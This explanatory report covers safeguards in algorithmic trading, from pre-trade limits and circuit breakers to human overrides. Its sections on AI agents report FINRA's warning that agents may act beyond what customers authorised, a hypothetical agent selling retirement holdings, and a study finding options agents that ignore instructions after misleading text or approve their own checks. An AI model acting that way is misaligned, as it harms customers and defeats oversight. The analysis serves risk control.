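Two Sigma used computer models to forecast the returns of securities and decide what to buy and sell for clients. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced a settlement with two of the group's companies. The SEC found that employees had recognised weaknesses in some of the models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. During that time the firm had no adequate written procedures to deal with them. The firm also failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models.

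The SEC sued the employee, Jian Wu, that September. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), it alleges that Wu secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. According to the agency, Wu had told Two Sigma that the models produced unique forecasts, but his changes made them closely replicate forecasts that the firm's other models already produced. Prosecutors brought a criminal case at the same time, which Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) describes. Wu was a fugitive that month.

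Copied forecasts can do harm even if the original forecast is good. Suppose a fund gives ten models equal weight and, unknown to its managers, one model's forecast is a copy of another's. The copied forecast now has a fifth of the weight instead of a tenth, so the fund bets more heavily on it than the managers intended. They also believe they have ten separate forecasts when they have nine. The SEC alleges that Two Sigma traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies.

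The changes cost certain clients at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid during the investigation. According to the indictment, they inflated Wu's pay to about $23 million in one year. The indictment also alleges that after the firm discovered the scheme, Wu made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings. The settlement also covered agreements that required departing staff to state that they had not complained to any government agency, so the penalties were not solely for the models. The firm told InvestmentNews that it had reported the problem itself in 2023 and promptly compensated the clients who lost money.

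Order limits would have been unlikely to help, because an order based on a copied forecast can be an ordinary size at an ordinary price. Automatically recording every change to a live model, in a log its developer could not edit, would have been more useful. Regularly comparing the models' forecasts would also have been more useful, since models that were supposed to differ had begun to produce similar forecasts. The SEC brought the case under the law on investment advisers' duties to clients. The market-access rule covers the orders a broker sends, not how an adviser's models produce their forecasts.

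### Limits on orders before they leave

RTS 6 requires several kinds of pre-trade control:

- **A price collar** blocks an order whose price is too far from a reference price. It can fail if the reference is out of date, or if it follows the market while the program itself is moving the price.
- **Limits on order size and value** block a single order that is unusually large. A program can stay within them and still buy far too much by sending many small orders.
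- **A message limit** caps how often a program sends, changes or cancels orders. A limit loose enough for a busy market maker may be too loose to catch a fault in a slower program.
- **A repeat-execution throttle** counts how many times a strategy has run. At a set number it disables the system until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- **Position and credit limits** cap what the firm may hold or owe in total. They depend on an accurate count of the orders already sent.

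Position limits can also miss a large risk if they apply to purchases minus sales. At Knight, the difference between the unwanted purchases and short sales was only about $350 million, a twentieth of their combined value.

ESMA expects hard blocks for every control in the list except the position and credit limits, and strongly recommends soft blocks as well. A trader must not be able to override a hard block, alone or with a colleague's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit thoroughly. RTS 6 allows a firm to send a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

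Soft blocks should have lower thresholds and alert monitoring staff as well as the trader. ESMA recommends making the trader take an active step to dismiss one, such as re-entering the order's details. This would probably catch more typing errors than the single click that Citigroup's system required. It would help less if the trader had misunderstood what the input box was for, because they would enter the same wrong number twice.

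All ten firms in the FCA's review had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server that every order had to pass through, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. But some firms had not clearly documented who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of them.

### A program that sends 50 orders a second

Suppose the fund with $10 million of capital wants to buy 10,000 shares at $50, in orders of 1,000. Its program fails to count what it has bought and sends the same order 50 times a second. It buys 50,000 shares a second, worth about $2.5 million, which is close to Knight's average pace. As in the earlier example of a runaway order, buying a million shares raises the price steadily from $50.00 to $52.50.

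The table shows when each limit would stop the program if it were the only one working. The settings are illustrative.

| Limit | Setting | Orders sent before it acts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one order | 10,000 shares | It never acts | None |
| Value of one order | $1 million | It never acts | None |
| Total for the parent order | 10,000 shares | 10 | 0.2 seconds |
| Order rate | 20 a second | 20 | 0.4 seconds |
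| Position | 50,000 shares | 50 | 1 second |
| Repeated executions | 100 | 100 | 2 seconds |
| Total value bought | $10 million | About 200 | 4 seconds |
| Price collar | 5% above the starting price | About 1,000 | 20 seconds |

The first two limits never stop the program because they apply to each order separately. Every order is for 1,000 shares, a tenth of the permitted size, and worth about $50,000, a twentieth of the permitted value. If the 10,000-share limit applied to the total over a minute, it would stop the program after ten orders. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps*, a summary of the ESMA briefing, lists such cumulative checks among ESMA's expectations because they prevent traders from avoiding a limit by splitting an order.

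The order-rate limit acts quickly here because it is set for a slow program. If it were set at 100 orders a second, it would never act. It must also block the program completely, because if it only delays the excess orders, the program will keep buying 20,000 shares a second, or 1.2 million a minute.

The position limit stops the program after 50 orders only if it counts orders as soon as they leave the firm. If it counts purchases instead, and the exchange's reports arrive half a second late, the program sends another 25 orders in that time and ends up with 75,000 shares instead of 50,000. RTS 6 deals with this by requiring firms to include every order in the calculation immediately after sending it.

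The price collar is the slowest because it responds only after the program has moved the price by 5%. If the collar used the latest market price as its reference, its limit would rise with the market and it might never trigger.

### Live monitoring

Monitoring covers trading that preset limits have not stopped. Under RTS 6, a firm must monitor its algorithmic trading in real time whenever it is sending orders. Both the trader in charge of the program and a separate risk function must do this. The risk function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that causes it, including when the firm's orders trigger an exchange's circuit breaker.

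In the example, the program sends 250 orders in five seconds and buys about $12.6 million of shares, more than the fund's entire capital. An alert that complies with the rule would therefore come too late to prevent the damage, though it could still limit it. RTS 6 requires staff to respond in a timely manner but sets no specific time limit.

The effectiveness of alerts also depends on who receives them and how many others arrive at the same time. Citigroup's covering desk passed on none of its 284 alerts. ESMA suggests that repeated soft blocks should trigger an alert, so that monitoring staff see the pattern and not just separate warnings.

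RTS 6 also requires automated surveillance for market manipulation. The alerts need only be ready by the start of the next trading day, or by its end if people do part of the work. The FCA found that at some firms a few staff had to investigate a large volume of these alerts.

### The kill switch

RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue it uses. The firm must also know which program, trader or client sent each order, so that it can stop one program without stopping the others. ESMA allows firms to use a button, a set of procedures or both, as long as a single decision can withdraw all the orders. The US market-access rule does not mention a kill switch by name.

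Cancelling orders would do little in the example if the program sends market orders, because they trade almost at once and 50 more follow in the next second. The firm also has to stop new orders from going out. RTS 6 covers this in a separate article on business continuity, which requires arrangements for shutting a program down.

Even a kill switch that does both leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought. It can also interrupt a two-part trade. Suppose a program buys $5 million of shares and is about to sell index futures to protect against a fall in the market. If someone stops it between the two steps, the firm owns the shares without the protection. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to have another way to manage open orders and positions, and to be able to shut a program down without causing disorderly trading.

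A firm also has to be able to use the kill switch itself. If it rents its program from a supplier, the supplier might be the only one able to stop it, so ESMA wants contracts to give the firm an unconditional right to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. The firm must also review and test its emergency arrangements every year and have a policy on when to use the switch, guidance that Knight's staff did not have.

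### Reconciliation after trading

In reconciliation, a firm compares its records with those of exchanges, brokers and clearing houses (a clearing house stands between buyer and seller until a trade is complete). RTS 6 requires firms to do this in real time if those parties provide their data in real time. If the records don't match, the firm investigates and may shut the program down.

In the example, after one second the program's record shows 10,000 shares still to buy, while the broker's shows 50,000 already bought. Comparing the two records continuously would expose the error quickly, but comparing them only at the end of the day would reveal it hours after the money had gone. The once-a-day checks at three South Korean crypto exchanges had the same weakness.

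Even frequent comparisons of two records can miss an error if the figures in both come from the same faulty source. They also can't reveal a bad decision that the firm recorded correctly. At Two Sigma, for example, the trades based on copied forecasts could have matched the brokers' records exactly.

### AI agents that exceed their authority

Most of these controls assume that the firm knows what the program is supposed to do. In the fund's case, the instruction is to buy 10,000 shares, so the firm can easily check whether the program has bought too many. A customer who gives a language-model agent a looser instruction leaves the agent to work out the details.

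According to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026), FINRA warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act beyond what the user intended and authorised, and that their many steps of reasoning can be hard to audit. It also warned that general-purpose agents may lack the financial knowledge for specialised tasks.

Suppose a customer tells an agent to reduce exposure if the market becomes much more volatile. The agent has to decide how much volatility is enough, which holdings to sell and how many. It might sell shares that the customer meant to keep for retirement. Each sale could comply with every size and price limit, and the broker's records would match the agent's.

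Brokers and platforms can limit a trading agent's permissions. The News International describes caps on order size, blocks on withdrawals, bans on leveraged trades and required approval before the agent sells long-term holdings. Since June 2026, Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has let customers connect assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to their accounts, within limits that the customer sets. These restrictions reduce the harm if the agent misunderstands the customer, but they can't detect the misunderstanding.

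### Missing safeguards in options-trading agents

In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined which safeguards exist in language-model agents that trade options. An option gives its buyer the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) shares at a fixed price until a set date. The seller receives a payment and must complete the trade if the buyer chooses to.

The researchers ran six searches on GitHub, a website where developers share code, and found 765 projects. After filtering by keyword and reading the rest, they judged 215 to be options agents. They then selected 26 systems to score:

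- all eight interfaces they found through which brokers let agents trade
- the two academic systems that qualified
- all seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars, the site's measure of popularity
- nine less popular projects, chosen to cover a range of designs

Each system was scored on 18 safeguards. A safeguard received full marks only if something outside the language model enforced it, such as ordinary code or the broker's rules. It received partial marks if it was optional, if the agent could bypass it, or if it relied on the model to follow an instruction. Instructions are less reliable because a model can misinterpret them, and misleading text may cause it to ignore them.

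| Safeguard | Systems that fully enforce it |
|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | 10 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Monitoring with a kill switch | 5 of 22 |
| Maximum possible loss calculated and capped before the trade | 4 of 22 |
| Agent has only the permissions it needs | 3 of 22 |
| Verification of where news and other text came from | 0 of 26 |
| Cross-check of market data against another source | 0 of 26 |
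| Separation of instructions from the material the agent reads | 0 of 26 |
| Full testing against deliberate manipulation | 0 of 26 |

Seventeen of the 26 could trade without a person approving each order, and 13 could enter positions with no upper limit on the loss. Those 13 included six of the eight broker interfaces. Four of the 13 limited the size of orders, but size is a poor measure of risk in options.

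A limit on the number of option contracts an agent can sell treats positions with very different maximum losses alike. Suppose an agent sells one put that obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each, buys another that lets it sell 100 shares at $95 each, and receives $1 a share overall. It can lose at most $4 a share, or $400. Without the second put, but still receiving $1 a share, it would lose $9,900 if the shares became worthless. It has sold one contract in both cases. If it sells a call without owning the shares, its potential loss has no ceiling, because a share price can rise without limit.

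Human approval does not necessarily prevent unlimited losses. Two of the broker interfaces allowed them even though the customer had to approve every order. A customer may see an ordinary order that brings in money and not notice that the protective part is missing. Another interface required the agent to pass a preliminary check before trading, but the agent could both request and complete the check itself. A further interface had limits on value and quantity in its code, but the part that handled options orders never used them.

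The scores come from public documents as they stood on a single date. A safeguard counted as present only if it was documented, even if the owner had switched it off. US brokers must also apply their own market-access controls, which an interface's documents may not describe. The study is therefore stronger evidence of what developers and brokers advertise than of how often agents place dangerous orders.

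It is also largely unclear how much money is at stake in the open-source projects. Of the 215 projects, 129 appeared within two weeks of a single programming competition and 161 had no stars, so many probably never traded with real money. The best protected systems were among the least popular. Two projects, one with no stars and the other with three, each fully enforced eight safeguards, but no broker interface enforced more than three.

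Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers calculate the worst possible loss of every order an agent sends, both for the whole order and for each part separately. The broker would reject any order whose possible loss is unlimited or exceeds the account's cap. The broker does not need to know why the agent wanted the trade, so the check works whether the agent misunderstood the customer, made a mistake or read something false.

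## Trading halts and price limits across a market

A firm's own controls can stop only its own program, not a fall in which hundreds of firms are selling. Exchanges can pause trading in one share or the whole market, refuse trades beyond a set price and cancel trades afterwards. These measures apply to both people and programs. Most respond only to prices, so they work even if nobody knows why the market is moving, but they also stop traders who have good grounds to buy or sell.

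### The US market-wide circuit breaker

A circuit breaker is an exchange rule that pauses trading when prices move too far too fast. The US market-wide version compares the S&P 500 share index with its previous day's close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an SEC page for investors, gives three thresholds. The table applies them to an index that closed at 7,000.

| Fall from previous close | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
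|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,510 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 6,090 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 5,600 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts how the exchanges have changed these thresholds several times. They introduced the first version in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day. In October 1997 a 4.54% fall halted trading. SEC staff considered that too small a fall to justify a halt, and the exchanges raised the lowest threshold to 10%. In the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% without triggering a halt. The exchanges lowered the threshold to 7% in 2012.

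### A price band, worked through

Price bands limit how far a single share can move within a few minutes. According to the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the US system, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), sets each band around a reference price, which is the share's average over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band extends 5% above and below that price for large companies and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and the bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

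Suppose a large company's share has averaged $25.00. Five per cent of that is $1.25, so the share can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. A big seller fills every bid down to $23.75 and still has shares to sell. The exchanges do not allow trades below that price, so the seller's remaining offer waits there. If buyers take the offer within 15 seconds, or the seller cancels it, trading continues. Otherwise trading pauses for five minutes and reopens with an auction.

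Most shares that reach a band recover within those 15 seconds. In 2025, shares reached a band 97,195 times and trading paused 10,763 times, or about 43 times per trading day.

Price bands respond to the speed of a fall more than its size, because the reference price follows the market. If a $25.00 share drops by 25 cents every five minutes, the band moves down with it. After an hour the share has fallen 12%, to $22.00, and trading has not paused.

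A band also does little to protect a firm whose own program has failed. The faulty program in the earlier example would reach a 5% band only after 20 seconds, when the fund would already own a million shares. Other traders benefit more, since the band stops them from buying at a price created by one firm's mistake.

Price bands have so far applied only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. Some US exchanges plan to trade shares almost around the clock on weekdays, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) adds overnight bands, which are due to start on 6 December 2026. The bands are based on two reference prices, the official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m. The upper band is 20% above the higher price, and the lower band is 20% below the lower one. If a share closes at $25 and last trades at $24 that evening, it can move between $19.20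 and $30.00 overnight. Reaching a band does not automatically pause trading, though the share's main exchange can halt trading until morning.

In their proposal, the LULD Plan's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the exchanges acknowledged that such bands can keep prices from adjusting to news. They considered this drawback acceptable in exchange for preventing trades at absurd prices when few people are trading.

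### Futures and cancelled trades

Futures exchanges set their own limits. According to the law firm Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), these vary by contract, and some stop trading briefly while others stop it for the day. CME, which lists the main US share-index futures, limits their overnight moves to 7%. It also has the automatic pause that stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds in 2010. During a market-wide halt in stocks, CME stops trading in its share-index futures too. It reopens them after ten minutes, five minutes before shares, to give stock traders a recent price to work from.

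Exchanges can also cancel executed trades, as they did after the 2010 flash crash. In March 2020, options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that they had reported after market-wide halts began.

Cancelling a trade protects someone who sold at a mistaken price, but it can hurt the trader who bought. Suppose a market maker buys 1,000 shares at $10 during a crash and sells them at $24 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the market maker has sold 1,000 shares it does not own and may have to pay $25 each to replace them. A firm that fears this has a reason to stay out of the market when buyers are scarcest. Price bands reduce the problem by blocking most trades at mistaken prices before they happen.

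### What a pause can achieve

IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* notes that the original purpose of the market-wide breaker was to give traders more time to assess information. During a halt, buyers can find out whether there is news and decide what a share is worth. Firms can check their data, positions and programs, and new bids can build up, as they did in the five-second pause of 2010. A halt doesn't help much if prices are falling for a good reason.

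The US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second. On all four days the S&P 500 fell further after the halt, reaching lows between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close. But trading was orderly, with every share in the index reopening within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices soon became less erratic.

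The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had probably calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were the exchanges, their self-regulator and advisers from large trading and investment firms, so they were partly judging their own system. They also had no similar days without a halt to compare with. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as the index neared the threshold that month, and thought it would probably have been fine without halts (Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

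Halts in single shares are much more common, so they provide larger samples. *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, an ESMA working paper by Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), examined 10,000 European halts from April to December 2016. According to a summary by the law firm Shearman & Sterling, prices were significantly less volatile after the halts, and the halts did not harm how prices reflect information. But the gap between the best bid and the best offer widened, which made trading more expensive. Some of the fall in volatility would probably have happened anyway, because halts come at extreme moments, after which markets often settle.

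### 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy sent US shares down sharply at the opening. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts that day, including 1,058 in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose units trade like shares. Those 1,058 halts affected 327 products, an average of more than three each, but 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

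A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns because traders profit from any gap. If a fund holds $100 of shares per unit and a unit's price drops to $90, a trader can buy the unit, sell the same shares for $100 and keep the difference. This trade requires reliable prices for the shares and the ability to sell them, and on 24 August many traders had neither. The New York Stock Exchange opened many shares late because its staff handled part of the process by hand. By 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to the SEC staff study summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

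The late openings also distorted the index that controls the market-wide breaker, because the index used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not opened. It showed a fall of only 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8%. The breaker never triggered, even though current prices suggested that the market had passed the 7% threshold.

Once a fund had paused, the reopening rules could hold its price down. NYSE Arca, which listed many of the funds, let reopening auctions set prices only within a narrow range. Suppose a fund worth $97 pauses at $80, and the auction can go no higher than $84. Buyers want far more shares at $84 than sellers offer, so many buy orders go unfilled. The price then rises quickly, reaches its upper band and pauses again. SEC staff found that Arca's auctions left many such imbalances (The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*)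 and that its narrow limits restricted how quickly funds could rebound (Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*).

The halts did not start the fall in prices. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, traced the pauses in funds to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of traders willing to quote prices. In the opening minutes, the number of fund units bid for or offered near the market price was more than 90% below normal. The halts and auction limits then made it harder for prices to recover.

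How a market reopens can matter as much as the decision to halt trading. By March 2020, Arca could extend a reopening auction when buy and sell orders did not balance. Funds with this arrangement were less likely to pause again after the market-wide halts than funds on Nasdaq, which did not have it at the time.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A move of 5% in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, give the timeline:

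| Date | 5% fall | 7% fall | Trading time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 1:12 p.m. | 1:33 p.m. | Less than 7 minutes |
| 7 January | 9:42 a.m. | 9:58 a.m. | About 1 minute |

The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days. It said the rule had not worked as expected and had amplified volatility, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2016).

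The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States. After the first halt, another small fall would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need cash had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. Chinese share prices also move more on ordinary days than American ones, which made a 5% threshold easier to reach. Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

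### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

The magnet effect is the idea that a threshold attracts prices towards itself. Suppose the US market is down 6.5% and a fund has to raise cash that day. If the fall reaches 7%, the fund can't sell for at least 15 minutes and doesn't know what price it will get afterwards. It may therefore sell now, and if enough funds do the same, they cause the halt they wanted to avoid. Designers who know the exact threshold can write a program that acts on the same reasoning much faster.

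*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how a circuit breaker can affect trading before it triggers a halt. Investors in the model dislike being unable to adjust their holdings during a halt, so they will hold shares near the threshold only at a lower price, which brings the halt closer. Trading in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020 broadly fitted the model's predictions. As the market neared a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility also tends to rise in falling markets with no circuit breaker, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase the threshold caused.

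Jian and colleagues made a more direct comparison in China, using second-by-second data on share-index futures from before and after the breaker took effect. As the index approached the threshold, ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall stayed about the same, which is evidence against a magnet effect. But sudden price jumps became more likely. Before the breaker, jumps were not significantly related to how close the index was to the same level. Traders also wanted to trade more urgently near the threshold, while the supply of waiting orders did not change. The evidence comes from only four trading days with the breaker, two of which had halts.

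Studies of the US halts in March 2020 did not find a magnet effect. The WFE, the exchanges' trade body, reported that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the 7% threshold, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% threshold. Two near misses are weak evidence, and both groups represent exchanges that run circuit breakers. Still, the US results are consistent with the view that the magnet effect depends on how the halt is designed. Traders have less to fear from a 15-minute halt, with the next threshold far away, than from being unable to trade for the rest of the day.

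Some researchers would change what triggers a halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a mathematical study, finds that halts based on volatility attract prices less than halts based on a price level. Chen suggests that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading, because a large fall can be a reasonable response to news.

### Where a halt does not reach

Each venue controls only its own trading, so a halt covers a whole market only if the venues agree to act together. US stock exchanges follow the same market-wide rule and receive the same automatic message. In March 2020 they stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds this way. But CME did not receive the message, so its staff listened on a conference call with the other exchanges and stopped futures trading by hand, about a minute after each threshold was crossed. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during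 those delays, and CME cancelled none of them.

If only one venue halts trading, selling can move to the others, as it did in several shares during the 2010 flash crash. Optiver, a large trading firm, points out in its statement *Market-wide circuit breakers* that the coordinated US rules do not apply outside regular trading hours, and asks for them to be extended.

Many cryptocurrency exchanges share no rule for halting trading, so no rule could pause them together during the forced sales of October 2025. If one exchange had halted alone, its customers with leveraged positions could not have closed them while the price kept falling elsewhere, and might have lost all their collateral by the time trading resumed. On a blockchain exchange with no administrator key, nobody can halt trading.

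### A market-wide kill switch for AI models

Existing circuit breakers react to prices, whatever the cause. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of a safeguard aimed at AI in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at a European Central Bank conference on 30 June. She asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that could restrict or halt all trading if AI models went wrong and caused a meltdown.

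Breeden worried that agents might respond to the same triggers in similar ways and make a crisis worse, especially if their goals had drifted from those their owners set. She argued that existing rules were not written for autonomous agents, and that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to keep a human in the loop every time an agent acts. She was referring to payments and shopping as well as trading.

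Breeden presented the kill switch as a research question and did not describe a design. The Bank could study it in its simulations of AI agents, along with other remedies such as building public-policy goals into the agents. She also said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. In January, Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed the public to potentially serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Breeden rejected that description in April, in a letter reporting no sign yet of firms using advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

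The switch would need to detect more than a price fall, since ordinary breakers already respond to that. It would have to tell a faulty model from many models reacting sensibly to bad news, and the orders could look identical. Labelling each order with the model behind it would help an exchange see if one model suddenly accounted for most of the selling, though the label would not show whether that model was wrong.

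False alarms would be a serious problem even for an accurate detector. A US trading day has 78 five-minute periods, which adds up to about 19,700 a year. A detector that gave a false alarm in one of every thousand would halt the market about 20 times a year. The existing market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on only five days between 1988 and the end of March 2020.

An exchange, a regulator or the company that supplies a model could hold the power to stop trading. An exchange can act quickly but sees only its own orders. A regulator could combine data from several venues, but would need legal power over all of them and staff ready to act within seconds. A model supplier could cut off every customer at once, but this might also disable the tools that firms were using to understand the problem. The supplier would see customers' requests to the model but not necessarily the resulting trades.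 CME's one-minute delay in 2020 shows that even a simple, expected instruction can be slow when people pass it on, and a program like Knight Capital's can do great damage in a minute.

The switch would probably stop some market-making programs, and the loss of liquidity could deepen the crash it was meant to stop. Suppose ten market makers each bid for 2,000 shares, and seven of them use the suspect model. A pension fund that uses no AI wants to sell 15,000 shares, which the ten can absorb. If the switch removes the seven, bids for only 6,000 shares remain, and the fund has to find buyers for the other 9,000 at lower prices.

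Halting all trading would avoid this imbalance, because the pension fund would have to wait too. But the market makers would still be needed when trading resumed. In the auctions that followed the March 2020 halts, the five most active firms generally accounted for a larger share of trading than in ordinary opening auctions. If several such firms depended on a model that was still switched off, the market would reopen with few buyers.

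A milder restriction could let the affected programs keep posting bids and offers but stop them from taking other traders' orders. That would preserve some liquidity while preventing the programs from selling directly into the remaining bids. If the model's prices were badly wrong, other traders would quickly trade against them, and the firms using the model would bear most of the loss.

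## When a human can intervene in time, and whether it helps

Most controls described so far act on a number, such as a price, a position or a count of orders. A person can also weigh news, a phone call from an exchange or a suspicion that the data are wrong, but takes far longer. An override is a human decision to stop, change or reverse what a trading system would do. Its value depends on how much the firm loses while the person responds, and on whether the person decides better than the program would have.

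### The cost of a slow response

A person's response time is the time it takes to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and do it. At Citigroup, noticing the mistaken sale took most of that time. Knight Capital's staff saw a problem when the market opened but then lost time looking for the fault.

A firm's loss while a person responds to a fault is roughly the rate of loss multiplied by the response time. If a faulty program loses $1 million a minute, and a person takes one minute to notice the problem, five to understand it, two to decide what to do and one to act, the firm loses about $9 million. Halving the time spent understanding the problem would save $2.5 million, while halving the time spent acting would save only $500,000. These figures are rough because the rate of loss can change, as it did at Knight.

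### When an automatic stop beats waiting

When an alarm goes off, the firm can have it stop the program immediately or leave the program running until a person has checked. Assume for now that the person always reaches the right answer. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, and let C be the cost of a needless stop, such as missed profits or a trade left half finished. The table shows what each choice costs after the alarm.

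| | Alarm is real | Alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Stop automatically | 0 | C |
| Wait for the person | r × T | 0 |

Waiting costs p·r·T on average, and stopping costs (1 − p)·C. An automatic stop is therefore better when:

p·r·T > (1 − p)·C

Dividing both sides by p·r gives the break-even response time:

T = (1 − p)·C / (p·r)

Suppose that only 5% of alarms are real and a needless stop costs $200,000. Stopping automatically then costs an average of $190,000 per alarm. If a real fault loses $1 million a minute, waiting for a person to decide costs less on average only if they take under 3.8 minutes. At Knight's average loss of about $10 million a minute, the limit is 23 seconds. If the fault loses $10,000 a day, the limit is 380 days, and a week spent investigating would cost the firm an average of $3,500 per alarm.

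By the same rule, an automatic stop can be justified even when most alarms are false. With Citigroup's response time of about 14 minutes and a loss of $1 million a minute, stopping automatically is better if more than about 1.4% of alarms are real.

A needless stop may also cost more the longer it lasts. If the program stays off until a person has checked it, and each minute out of the market costs c, then C equals c × T. The response time appears on both sides of the rule and cancels out:

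p·r > (1 − p)·c

If 5% of alarms are real and a real one means losing $1 million a minute, stopping automatically is better than trading until a person responds, as long as being out of the market costs less than about $53,000 a minute. A slower response raises the cost of both choices in the same proportion.

### What human error does to the rule

People sometimes dismiss real alarms and sometimes stop a healthy program. Suppose the person misses a fraction m of real faults, each of which then runs for a further time D until something else stops it. Suppose also that the person needlessly stops the program after a fraction f of false alarms. The break-even time becomes:

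T = (1 − p)(1 − f)·C / (p·r) − m·D

If a person misses 20% of real faults and needlessly stops the program after 10% of false alarms, the first term falls from 3.8 minutes to 3.4 at $1 million a minute. If a missed fault runs for another 30 minutes, the second term is six minutes, so the result is negative. Even a person who answered instantly would do worse than the automatic stop, because a few missed faults cost more than all the needless stops.

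At $10,000 a day, if a missed fault runs for another 90 days, the break-even time for the same person falls only from 380 days to 324. The owner of a system that trades as slowly as Tech Trader therefore has time to investigate an alarm and ask a colleague, and can tolerate occasional mistakes.

A slow system may have no alarm, so someone has to decide how often to check it. Suppose each check costs $2,000 of an expert's time, a fault appears about once in 250 trading days, and each fault loses $10,000 a day until the next check. Checking every ten days then costs $200 a day in expert time and an average of $200 a day in losses. Checking more or less often raises the total. *Predictable Forward Performance Processes* (2021) studies a more general version of this problem, in which an expert periodically updates a trading program's assumptions about the market and each assessment is costly.

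None of these calculations include any losses after the stop, when the firm still holds whatever the program has bought. To end those losses, the firm has to sell, possibly at the worst moment.

### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several successful quantitative hedge funds suffered losses far outside their past experience. The funds were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and sold short a similar amount of others so that a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on their returns. By the following week, some were down 5% to 30% for the month.

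Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' accounts, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better:

weight of a share = −(1/N) × (its return yesterday − the average return yesterday)

Here N is the number of shares. Before trading costs, the strategy earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 but only 0.15% in 2006. A fund would have needed more leverage to keep its returns up, so the researchers also simulated positions worth eight times the fund's capital. This multiplies the returns by four, because the unleveraged version already holds $2 of positions for every $1 of capital, half bought and half sold short.

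| August 2007 | Unleveraged | With leverage of 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Week | −0.43% | −1.72% |

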